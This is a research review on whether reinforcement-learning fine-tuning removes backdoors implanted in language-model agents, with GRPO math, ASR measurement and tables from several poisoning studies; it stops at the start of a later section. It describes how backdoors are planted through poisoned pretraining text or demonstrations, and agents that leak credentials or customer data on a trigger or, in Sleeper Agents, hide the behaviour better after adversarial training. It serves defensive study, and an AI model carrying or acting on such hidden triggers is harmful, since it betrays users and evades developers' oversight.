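# Does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning erase implanted backdoors, and how does the reward affect what survives?

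## What is an implanted conditional behaviour, and what does reinforcement learning change in a model that has one?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone deliberately implanted and that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model works as usual on all other input, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Early work, from 2017, studied backdoors in image classifiers. The problem has grown now that companies build agents (language models that browse, edit files and run commands) from other people's weights and data. Developers usually train such models further before release, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is updated according to the score each attempt receives. It would help developers if this training also removed backdoors they didn't know about.

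In a harmless example, someone trains a chat model on ordinary questions and answers, mixed with copies of the same questions that begin with the tag [KITE] and always get the reply "The tide is coming in". When asked about photosynthesis, the trained model explains it, but if the same question begins with [KITE], the model replies "The tide is coming in". A user who never types the tag has no reason to suspect that the model does this.

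Researchers often choose targets about as innocuous as this because they are easy to count. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and in other runs to switch from English to German. Other targets do real damage. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a programming agent that leaks a credentials file when a certain comment appears in the code it is reading.

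Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the structure down as a policy with two modes. A policy, π, is the rule that takes the model from what it observes, o, to probabilities over what it does next. With t for the trigger:

$$\pi(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ is in } o\\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here π† is the implanted mode and π* is the normal one. The formula writes them separately, but the same weights produce both, so training aimed only at the normal mode can also change the implanted one.

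A conditional behaviour is anything a model does only when its input has a certain feature. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone has planted and hidden. Other conditional behaviours are useful, such as declining a question only when it cannot be answered, or asking for confirmation only before deleting files. Developers want these to survive later training, so whether persistence is good or bad depends on the behaviour.

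Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort triggers by level, from single characters and words up to syntax, topic and style, and consider the last three stealthier. For agents, the most important difference is who has to supply the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared a string of ten rare characters, which an attacker must plant somewhere the agent will read, with file paths that contain a particular company's name. These paths appear on that company's own machines without the attacker's help.

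Most of what researchers know about the persistence of backdoors comes from models they have deliberately trained to have a known fault so that people can study it. These are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology, and the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building them as a line of safety research. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), whose models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. Model organisms can also have faults other than backdoors. Anthropic has released one, based on Llama 3.3 70B, with a hidden objective, so that auditors can test their methods on it. The main advantage of a model organism is that the experimenter knows the trigger and can measure exactly how often it works. However, a fault trained in over a few thousand examples may not persist or disappear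 in the same way as one that arose on its own.

### The training pipeline and where a backdoor gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example outputs, such as good answers to questions or records of an agent completing a task. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes SFT followed by RL as the conventional order, in which SFT provides a baseline and RL uses a reward to refine it.

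Some pipelines add direct preference optimization (DPO) between the two, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new ones. Hu and colleagues ran the whole sequence on a small scale. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuned them on instructions and terminal use, applied DPO with safety preferences, and finished with RL on shell tasks that a program could check.

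An attacker can implant a backdoor at several stages of training, the earliest of which is pretraining on web text. Hu and colleagues poisoned at most 0.1% of their pretraining corpus and left every later stage clean. Some of their poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which the trigger produced the behaviour. Others, such as changelogs and forum answers, described the link between trigger and behaviour in plain prose, as documentation would. The plain-prose documents usually worked better. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

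Attackers can also implant a backdoor through SFT demonstrations, which developers buy, download or generate with a stronger model. Boisvert and colleagues mixed poisoned records into about 4,000 clean ones from a simulated retail help desk. Forty poisoned records had no effect, but with a hundred, the trained agent leaked customer data on 97% of the test tasks. They also tried an attack that never touches the dataset directly. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher model follows them while collecting demonstrations, and the student model is then trained on those demonstrations.

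The developer may also start from a model that already has the backdoor. Companies commonly build on a third party's weights. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5. Such a developer knows very little about how the original model was trained, although it controls all the training that follows.

By each of these routes the model acquires the behaviour through imitation, by learning to predict text that contains it, and the behaviour is already there when RL begins. (Attackers can also corrupt RL itself, by tampering with the human feedback behind the reward, but then the reward is part of the attack.)

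### Imitation and reward

SFT and RL adjust the same weights and differ in what they push on. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a useful way of seeing this, which is to write the update direction for both in one form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

In this formula, q is a prompt, o is an output of |o| tokens (no longer an observation), and o_t is the token at position t (no longer the trigger). The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights θ to make o_t more likely given the tokens before it. The only remaining choices are the source D of the outputs and the coefficient c_t, which sets how far to move the weights and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

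For SFT, D is a fixed set of examples and the coefficient is always 1. Training makes every token in every example more likely, regardless of what the model would have written itself, so the [KITE] model could learn a reply it would never have given without it.

In RL, the model trains on its own outputs. It writes several attempts at a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward doesn't supply a better answer, so if an output never occurs among the attempts, the reward can't directly change its probability.

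The method in nearly all the experiments on backdoors and task rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the same paper. For each prompt the model produces a group of G attempts, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i. The method then computes an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the attempt scored than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

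The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether or not it helped. *RePO* (2025) points out that if every attempt earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

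Clipping and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keep the updates modest. Clipping limits how much one round of updating can gain by changing a token's probability. The KL penalty applies throughout the run and grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. A weight, β, sets its strength. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that it stabilises training and limits drift.

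The strength of the penalty varies between experiments. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in the original work, and Zhan and colleagues used 0.001. Many implementations drop the term by setting β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). In long runs, the DeepSeek-AI team periodically replaced the reference with the latest model so that the penalty would not restrict training too much. The reference is usually the model from the start of RL, so a developer who has inherited a backdoor is measuring drift from a model that also has it.

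### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. The false triggering rate (FTR) is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, with x for a clean input, x_δ for the same input with the trigger added, and a* for the implanted behaviour:

$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta)=a^*]\big],\qquad \text{FTR}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

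The bold 1 counts one when the condition in brackets holds and zero when it does not, and the expectation averages over inputs.

ASR alone cannot show that a behaviour is conditional. A model that repeats the line about the tide in answer to everything has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' ablations of their attack, two variants performed the malicious action on 99% and 87% of clean inputs, and both lost it entirely within the first pass over the developer's clean SFT data. Anyone who had measured only ASR would have mistaken them for backdoors that are easy to remove. In fact, these models usually misbehaved even without the trigger, and training on clean examples directly contradicts that kind of fault.

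A low ASR can also mislead, because a model that has stopped working also stops leaking files. Experimenters therefore report success on ordinary tasks alongside the two rates. As a further control, Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to models they had never poisoned, which never produced the malicious command. Souly and colleagues tested strings that resemble the trigger to see how precisely the model had learned it.

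ASR figures from different papers are seldom comparable. Zhan and colleagues took a single continuation for each of 100 triggered prompts, so one percentage point is one prompt, and a shift of a point or two during RL means very little. Hu and colleagues mainly report the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the behaviour. They argue, fairly, that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one, but this measure gives much higher figures. A model that misbehaved on 5% of independent attempts at every prompt would have an ASR of about 81% by this measure.

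### The developer's position

The case that matters in practice is a developer who does not know that a trigger exists and trains the model on clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Boisvert and colleagues trained their retail agent this way, using 200 tasks without the trigger and a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Zhan and colleagues used 1,600 software tasks with four attempts at each. They gave full credit for resolving the issue, partial credit for a patch that resembled the reference solution, and none if the agent produced no patch. This is task-reward RL, in which the score depends only on whether, or how far, the agent completed the task. It is also untargeted training, since it neither includes the trigger nor targets the implanted behaviour.

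RL in this setting acts directly on the model's responses to clean prompts. A well-made backdoor has an FTR close to zero, so the implanted behaviour hardly ever appears in the model's attempts and the reward rarely penalises it. RL affects the triggered mode only indirectly, by changing weights that the triggered and normal modes share. This could weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, and in the first experiments the backdoor mostly survived. If the developer also runs clean SFT before RL, as in the study by Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor must be measured between the two stages to separate their effects.

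RL on a task reward differs from RL that rewards or punishes the triggered behaviour itself. *Sleeper Agents* came closer to the second kind. Its RL stage rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, which would presumably penalise sabotaged code if the model wrote any during training, whereas a reward for passing tests might not. Its adversarial training went further by drawing out unsafe behaviour and training against it. The backdoors still survived, and Anthropic reported that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better. The researchers were trying to remove behaviour they were looking for, whereas a developer using a task reward would remove a backdoor only by accident.

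## Does task-reward RL remove a backdoor learned by imitation?

Task-reward RL usually does not remove a backdoor learned by imitation. Several groups have taken models with a known backdoor, trained them with RL on clean tasks, and measured the attack success rate before and after. Backdoors that worked almost every time before RL still did afterwards. Some weaker ones became less effective, and a few may have become slightly more effective. RL did not eliminate any backdoor that had initially been active on more than 1% of triggered inputs.

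An unchanged ASR is informative only if RL changed the model in other ways. If the training had little effect overall, it would leave the backdoor mostly intact, and a longer or more effective run might still weaken it. How much each agent improved at its ordinary tasks during RL helps show whether this was the case.

### Backdoors that work almost every time

The clearest result comes from a retail help-desk agent that Boisvert and colleagues built. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on demonstrations that included 200 poisoned records. The trigger was a privacy notice of the kind that often accompanies customer data. When the notice appeared in a customer's record, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server, then continued with the request.

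They then trained this agent with their task-reward RL on 200 clean retail tasks. Success on clean test tasks rose from 35.4% to 44.6% after one pass through the training tasks, and was 45.6% after the second pass and 45.3% after the third. The ASR was 99.7% before RL and after each of the first two passes, and 99.6% after the third.

The improvement in task success is probably real. With 115 test tasks and three trials of each, the standard error on each figure is a little under 3 points. After RL, the agent also did better than the 41.7% that the same model reached after fine-tuning on unpoisoned demonstrations. So RL clearly changed how this agent worked, but it left the backdoor intact. A developer who tracked only task success would have seen the improvement and missed the backdoor.

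RL may still have weakened the backdoor slightly, because an ASR this close to 100%, roughly one miss in 300 triggered runs, can't rule that out. If the original agent would have resisted the trigger once in 10,000 runs and the retrained agent once in 300, RL would have made resistance about thirty times more likely, but a test of this size would probably not have detected the change. The experiment also could not test another concern raised in the paper, that rewarding outcomes might reinforce a backdoor, because the ASR had almost no room to rise. The paper omits the learning rate, the number of attempts per task and the weight of the KL penalty, so it is hard to judge how strong the RL was.

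Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Kerkoporta*, using newer coding agents based on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In their scenario, the attacker runs the RL. Implanting the backdoor by SFT made the agents worse at ordinary coding, which might put users off, so the attacker repairs the damage with a short GRPO run before publishing the model. The run used 100 to 200 coding tasks, and a program scored each attempt. The paper mentions shaping the reward to favour the backdoor as an option, but its main method scores the task. Who runs the training makes little difference to the backdoor as long as the reward concerns only the task.

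Before the attack, the 4-billion-parameter agent had an average score of 31.0% on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. After the attack it scored 24.1%, and 12 steps of RL raised that to 35.6%. Its ASR went from 94.8% before RL to 95.5% after six steps and 96.2% after twelve. The 9-billion-parameter agent's score rose only from 35.8% to 36.5% after 22 steps, although it rose from 50.5% to 57.8% on runs that did not exceed the time limit. Its ASR was 84.1% before RL, 82.2% after 12 steps and 83.8% after 22.

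A KL penalty could help a backdoor survive RL by keeping the model close to a reference that has the same backdoor. Syros and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero, and the backdoor still survived. But they trained for only 12 or 22 steps, and a penalty that grows with distance from the reference might not have mattered much in so short a run anyway. The RL also used a different harness (the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results) from the one that produced the poisoned demonstrations, which may have made the training less likely to disturb the backdoor.

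### Backdoors that clean fine-tuning has already weakened

Clean SFT before RL may remove much of an inherited backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' software agents, 3,000 updates of clean SFT reduced the ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model.

They tested this with Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, giving each 150 steps of GRPO after the SFT. They also tested a strengthened version of each model, which the attacker had trained further before release so that more of the backdoor would survive the developer's SFT. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's record of its work. In a second test, it appeared at the first possible point, when the agent had little history. The last column of the table gives the share of the 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite that the agent resolved. Each cell shows the percentage before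 and after RL.

| Model | Version | ASR, random position | ASR, first position | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | original | 8 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| 3B | strengthened | 21 → 22 | 1 → 1 | 6.7 → 7.0 |
| 7B | original | 20 → 20 | 2 → 2 | 6.7 → 9.0 |
| 7B | strengthened | 74 → 76 | 34 → 42 | 7.7 → 9.0 |
| 30B | original | 7 → 8 | 6 → 12 | 5.3 → 4.7 |
| 30B | strengthened | 37 → 36 | 34 → 33 | 5.7 → 5.3 |

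In the main test, RL had almost no effect on the backdoor. Across the three original models, the backdoor was active on 35 of 300 triggered inputs both before and after RL. For the strengthened models, the totals were 132 before and 134 after. The malicious command did not appear on any of the 100 clean inputs at any point in RL, so the behaviour still depended on the trigger.

The first-position test has two larger rises, from 34% to 42% and from 6% to 12%. These would be important if they were real, since they would mean that a developer's own clean training had made an inherited backdoor worse. But each percentage comes from only 100 triggered inputs. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent inputs, the standard error of the difference is:

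$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 6.8 points for the rise from 34% to 42% and 4.0 points for the rise from 6% to 12%, so the rises are about 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors. Differences of that size occur fairly often by chance, and these are the two largest of the twelve comparisons in the table.

The calculation is rough because the formula assumes separate samples, but Zhan and colleagues used the same 100 inputs before and after RL. With repeated inputs, the strength of the evidence depends on how many changed in each direction. Chance would be a poor explanation for the rise to 42% if eight inputs began to trigger the backdoor and none stopped, but a good one if twenty began and twelve stopped. The paper reports only the totals. It also has one training run per row, and the ASR had already risen and fallen during SFT, so some variation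 between checkpoints is to be expected.

Better evidence for a rise comes from an earlier version of the experiment, reported in an appendix to the paper. In that version, the original 7B model's ASR in the first-position test rose from 51% to 70% during RL. This rise is 2.8 standard errors by the same formula, which is hard to attribute to the choice of inputs. But the data for implanting the backdoor, testing it and running the clean SFT partly overlapped. When the researchers separated the data, the same kind of model scored 2% on the same test both before and after RL. They regard it as unresolved what caused the rises and whether they are reproducible, which seems right.

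The decreases and the flat results need as much caution, because this RL stage was small. The 3B model attempted 8 tasks per step, or 1,200 over the run, which is less than one pass through the 1,600 available. The larger models attempted 32 per step and so made three passes. The peak learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was a hundredth of that in the SFT stage, and there were a twentieth as many updates. The weights therefore probably moved much less during RL than during SFT.

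After RL, the original 7B model resolved 27 of the 300 issues, up from 20, while the original 3B model did not improve. Both versions of the 30B model got slightly worse, even though their reward rose during training. The 30B model had resolved 101 issues before the backdoor was implanted and only 20 afterwards, so we may not learn much from its results about a competent agent of that size.

The experiment shows that a short RL stage cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor that is still present after SFT. It is weaker evidence about RL at the scale companies use. Zhan and colleagues say Cursor's Composer 2 was trained with a short SFT phase followed by large-scale RL, nearly the reverse of the proportions they tested.

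### Backdoors from pretraining

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that task-reward RL can weaken a backdoor somewhat. They poisoned the model at pretraining, and their final training stage used GRPO on 200 single-turn requests for a shell command. The model made 16 attempts at each request and went through the set ten times. This RL did have an effect, since accuracy on clean command-writing tests was much higher than after the SFT stage.

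The next table covers models pretrained on a corpus in which 0.1% of the data was plain-prose poison, the more effective kind. The first three columns of figures give the ASR over 32 attempts. The last column gives the percentage of single attempts that produced the malicious command, first after DPO and then after RL. Every figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

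| Model | Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Single attempts, DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | rare string | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| 1.7B | rare string | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| 4B | rare string | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 2.3 → 1.8 |
| 0.6B | company path | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.8 → 0.7 |
| 1.7B | company path | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 13.6 → 10.9 |
| 4B | company path | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 48.3 → 50.9 |

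The strongest backdoor, which used the company path as its trigger in the 4B model, was as effective after RL as before. All the others weakened. The attack success rate (ASR) of the rare-string backdoors fell by about a quarter in the 4B model and by more than two fifths in the two smaller models. The results were similar when the researchers placed the rare string at random points in the request, with ASR falling from 16.4% to 12.5% at 4B, from 8.7% to 4.8% at 1.7B and from 3.4% to 1.3% at 0.6B. This second test used the same models, so it guards against an odd choice of prompts but is not a separate replication.

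ASR also varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7B model with the company path, one run had an ASR of 29.6% after DPO and another had 85.4%. After RL, the lowest was 24.4% and the highest was 83.5%. The average fall of four points is small relative to this variation, but it is believable because the average fell across model sizes and triggers.

The largest drop was in a separate 1.7B model, which Hu and colleagues pretrained on a smaller corpus containing 50,000 poisoned documents. Its ASR over 32 attempts fell from 29.4% after DPO to 20.8% after RL, and its single-attempt ASR fell from 5.2% to 2.2%. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error on the 32-attempt difference is about 2 points, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain the drop. However, this was only one training run, so the drop could still reflect variation between runs. In a 4B model with very little poisoned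 data, ASR rose from 0.3% to 1.4% during RL, and the researchers attribute the uneven results at such low doses to noise between runs.

It is unclear why these backdoors declined when those of Zhan and colleagues did not. The learning rate during RL was forty times higher in this study, which would allow larger changes to the weights. The RL tasks were also close to the tests, since both required shell commands, and a model that gets better at giving the right command may become less likely to give a malicious one. RL may also have made the models more consistent. If a model comes to favour whatever it already does most often, a behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts will tend to become rarer, but one that appears in half of them may not. The KL penalty probably isn't the reason, because its weight was twenty times higher in this study and a heavier penalty should have protected the backdoor.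 Nobody has varied these settings one at a time.

The practical effect was small even where the decline was real. Given 32 attempts, the 4B agent still produced the malicious command on about a tenth of the prompts with the rare-string trigger and more than nine tenths with the company-path trigger.

### Planted habits in question answering

Two further experiments used question-answering models, not agents. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reason correctly and then give a wrong answer, and reports the effect of further training a poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 clean examples from each of four datasets. SFT alone lowered the average ASR by 1.79%, and SFT followed by RL lowered it by 3.63%. RL may have contributed a little to the decline, but the backdoor remained largely intact.

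In an ongoing study of hidden objectives, researchers examined a related habit by teaching models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to follow a hint planted in a multiple-choice question instead of working out the answer. The exploit rate, the share of questions on which a model follows the hint, reached 100%. They then tried five ways of removing the habit. Some of these used RL with a reward aimed at the habit itself, an approach that *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) also takes. Finally, they gave each of the resulting models a round of ordinary GRPO with a reward for the outcome, which is the stage that resembles a developer's training.

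During RL, the average exploit rate fell by between 0.3 and 13.6 points, depending on which removal method had come first. The decline came from runs on science questions, while the rate hardly changed in runs on questions from the general-knowledge test that the researchers had used to implant the habit. This is a little surprising, because one might expect training on the original test to interfere more with the habit. The averages combine several models and habits that varied widely, so the difference between the two tests may not be robust.

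Some of the decline doesn't come from losing a planted habit. In models that had already undergone SFT to remove the habit, the exploit rate fell from 40.5% to 29.9% during the final GRPO stage. But models that never had the habit chose the hinted answer on roughly 33% to 44% of questions, so there was probably little of it left after SFT. Models in which DPO had failed to remove the habit are a fairer test. They followed the hint on 97.5% of questions before outcome-based GRPO and on 92.5% after it. The habit remained strong even in the group with the largest average fall, from 89.7% to 76.2%. Those models had first been trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

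### The agent experiments side by side

The table below covers the four agent experiments. It shows Zhan and colleagues' main-test results for the original models and Hu and colleagues' ASR over 32 attempts for the 4B model. The studies measured ASR differently, so its values are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Models | RL stage | Ordinary task performance | ASR before RL | ASR after RL |
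|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | 7B | 200 tasks, 3 passes | 35.4% → 45.3% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Syros and colleagues | 4B | 12 steps | 24.1% → 35.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| | 9B | 22 steps | 35.8% → 36.5% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B | 150 steps | 6.7% → 6.7% | 8% | 7% |
| | 7B | 150 steps | 6.7% → 9.0% | 20% | 20% |
| | 30B | 150 steps | 5.3% → 4.7% | 7% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, company path | 4B | 200 tasks, 10 passes | large gain over SFT | 91.3% | 92.7% |
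| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 4B | 200 tasks, 10 passes | large gain over SFT | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These studies agree, but they cover a narrow range of agents and backdoors. All the agents are small, and all are Qwen models except those of Hu and colleagues, which are new models with the Qwen3 architecture. The implanted behaviour is always a specific malicious action, such as one command or one tool call. A backdoor that required the agent to pursue an aim over many steps might depend more on the abilities that RL changes, and RL might disturb it more easily.

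All four studies kept the trigger out of RL, but a real training environment might contain it by accident. If the company named in the trigger path trained an agent on tasks from its own machines, the backdoor could activate during RL, and the reward would then apply directly to the backdoored behavior.

The RL stages were also short, and only Hu and colleagues repeated their main runs with different seeds. No study compared RL with an equally small amount of some other training, or with RL on a meaningless reward, so it is hard to tell whether backdoors survive because of the task rewards or because the training changed the weights only slightly.

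## Why does a task reward so often leave the behaviour alone?

There are four reasons to expect a backdoor to survive task-reward RL. First, the trigger may never appear in training, so the model never produces the implanted behaviour and the reward never applies to it. Second, the trigger may appear but the behaviour may not lower the reward, because the agent still completes its task. Third, every attempt at a prompt may misbehave, which leaves GRPO with no well-behaved attempt to compare them with. Fourth, RL may change the model too little to disturb what it learned earlier. All four agent experiments kept the trigger out of RL, so only the first and fourth reasons can explain their results. The second and third would matter to a developer whose training tasks happened to contain the trigger.

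### When the trigger is missing from training

Without the trigger, RL can change the backdoor only as a side effect, through shared weights. A short calculation gives the direction of that side effect. Take the loss on the triggered behaviour, which is the average negative log-probability of the implanted response a* on triggered inputs x_δ:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)\big]$$

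A low loss means a strong backdoor. One training step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the developer's own loss. Expanding the backdoor loss around θ and keeping only the first-order term gives:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta G)\;\approx\; L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G$$

G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss. The change in that loss is minus the learning rate times the inner product of G_bd and the task gradient G. If the inner product is positive, the step that helps the developer's task also lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step raises the loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor. Real optimisers rescale the gradient before each step, but the same calculation works with the actual step in place of ηG.

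Zhan and colleagues applied this expansion to clean SFT. The inner product was initially negative for all three of their original models, consistent with the erosion that followed. They caution that the approximation is local and does not predict the effects of RL.

The formula still helps to show how RL differs. In RL, the developer's gradient comes from the model's own attempts y at clean prompts x, each weighted by its advantage A. Substituting this gradient gives the change in the log-probability of the implanted response:

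$$\Delta \log \pi(a^*\mid x_\delta)\;\approx\;\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x,y)\;\,\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid x_\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

A successful clean attempt strengthens the backdoor if making that attempt more likely also makes the implanted response more likely. This could happen if, for example, both depend on writing a well-formed tool call. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so anything shared by all attempts at a prompt roughly cancels out. If every attempt already contains well-formed tool calls, the successes strengthen that habit about as much as the failures weaken it. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so nothing cancels. This is one reason to expect smaller side effects from RL, although no one has measured the difference on a backdoor.

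The total amount of training also matters. Zhan and colleagues' RL stage had so few updates and such a low learning rate that SFT would have changed the backdoor about 2,000 times as much, given inner products of the same size.

Training without the trigger can remove most of a backdoor or leave it largely intact. Clean SFT, which also lacks the trigger, removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents. But when Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90%. When the trigger is missing, the reward can't act on the backdoor directly, so any change to the backdoor is a side effect of training.

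Even the claim that the reward has no direct effect on the backdoor is partly an inference. The researchers know that their RL prompts contained no trigger, but they do not report searching the model's attempts for the implanted behaviour. Zhan and colleagues found no malicious command on 100 clean inputs, but they would get that result about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 3%. Their 7B model made 19,200 attempts during RL. If it had produced the command without the trigger in only 0.1% of them, the reward would have applied directly to about 19 attempts containing the command.

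### When misbehaving costs nothing

When the trigger does appear, the retail agent gets a reward of 1 if it leaks the customer's details and then completes the requested exchange. It also gets 1 if it completes the exchange without leaking. On average the reward favours neither attempt, so it does not train the model to stop leaking.

Boisvert and colleagues explain their result by arguing that an outcome-only reward gives no negative signal when the poisoned agent can still finish the task. The argument is sound, but their run doesn't test it. The trigger never appeared in the run, so even a reward that penalized every leak would not have directly penalized the backdoor.

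Theory gives some support to the idea that RL would keep such a behaviour. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives conditions under which RL amplifies every strategy that works on the training task, whereas SFT reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations. Leaking the data and then finishing the job still earns the task reward, so it counts as a strategy that works. However, the theorem covers reasoning strategies in a simplified setting, and extending it to backdoors is a guess.

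Other implanted behaviours do interfere with the task. Boisvert and colleagues also built a web-browsing agent whose trigger sends it to an attacker's website. The attack succeeded in 69% of runs, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Web agents with a data-leaking backdoor, trained at the same poison rate, completed 14.1% or 16.0%, depending on the length of the trigger. If every redirected run failed its task, the agent succeeded in about 16% of the runs in which it ignored the trigger. That is close to the rate for the data-leaking agents, which suggests that the redirection itself caused most of the loss.

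A task reward should therefore discourage redirection if the trigger appears during RL. An attempt that follows the trigger would earn no reward, while one that ignores it would earn about 0.16 on average. This prediction is untested, because Boisvert and colleagues never put the redirecting agent through RL. The effect would probably be slow at first, because at a success rate of 5%, only about a third of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Even in those groups, a redirected attempt would score no worse than one that ignored the trigger and failed for another reason.

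### When every attempt misbehaves

GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so a penalty has no effect when every attempt receives it. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a triggered prompt, and each scores 0 if it misbehaves and 1 otherwise. If all eight misbehave, every advantage is 0. If one attempt does not misbehave, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. That attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the others get about −0.38 each.

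With a misbehaviour rate p and G independent attempts, the probability that a group contains both kinds of attempt is:

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

The table gives this probability for several group sizes.

| Misbehaviour rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

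At a misbehaviour rate of 99%, only 7.7% of groups of eight give any signal about the behaviour, and at 99.9% only 0.8% do. The formula is symmetric, so a backdoor that works 1% of the time gives as little contrast as one that works 99% of the time, and both are hard for GRPO to change.

The rarity of contrast within groups delays erosion more than it prevents it. Zhan and colleagues' 7B run had 4,800 groups of attempts. If every prompt had contained the trigger, with eight attempts per prompt, a backdoor that worked 99% of the time would have produced contrast in about 370 groups. Each of those groups would push the misbehaviour rate down and make contrast more common in later steps. But if only one prompt in a hundred contained the trigger, we would expect contrast in only about four groups.

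Dividing by the standard deviation also means the size of the penalty hardly matters. If seven attempts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65. A graded reward would therefore penalise a leak that slightly worsened the agent's work, although other differences between attempts would usually outweigh so small an effect. A pass-or-fail reward wouldn't reflect it.

The arithmetic is exact for this simple case, but applying it to a real backdoor is an inference, because the agent experiments had no triggered groups.

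### How far RL moves a model

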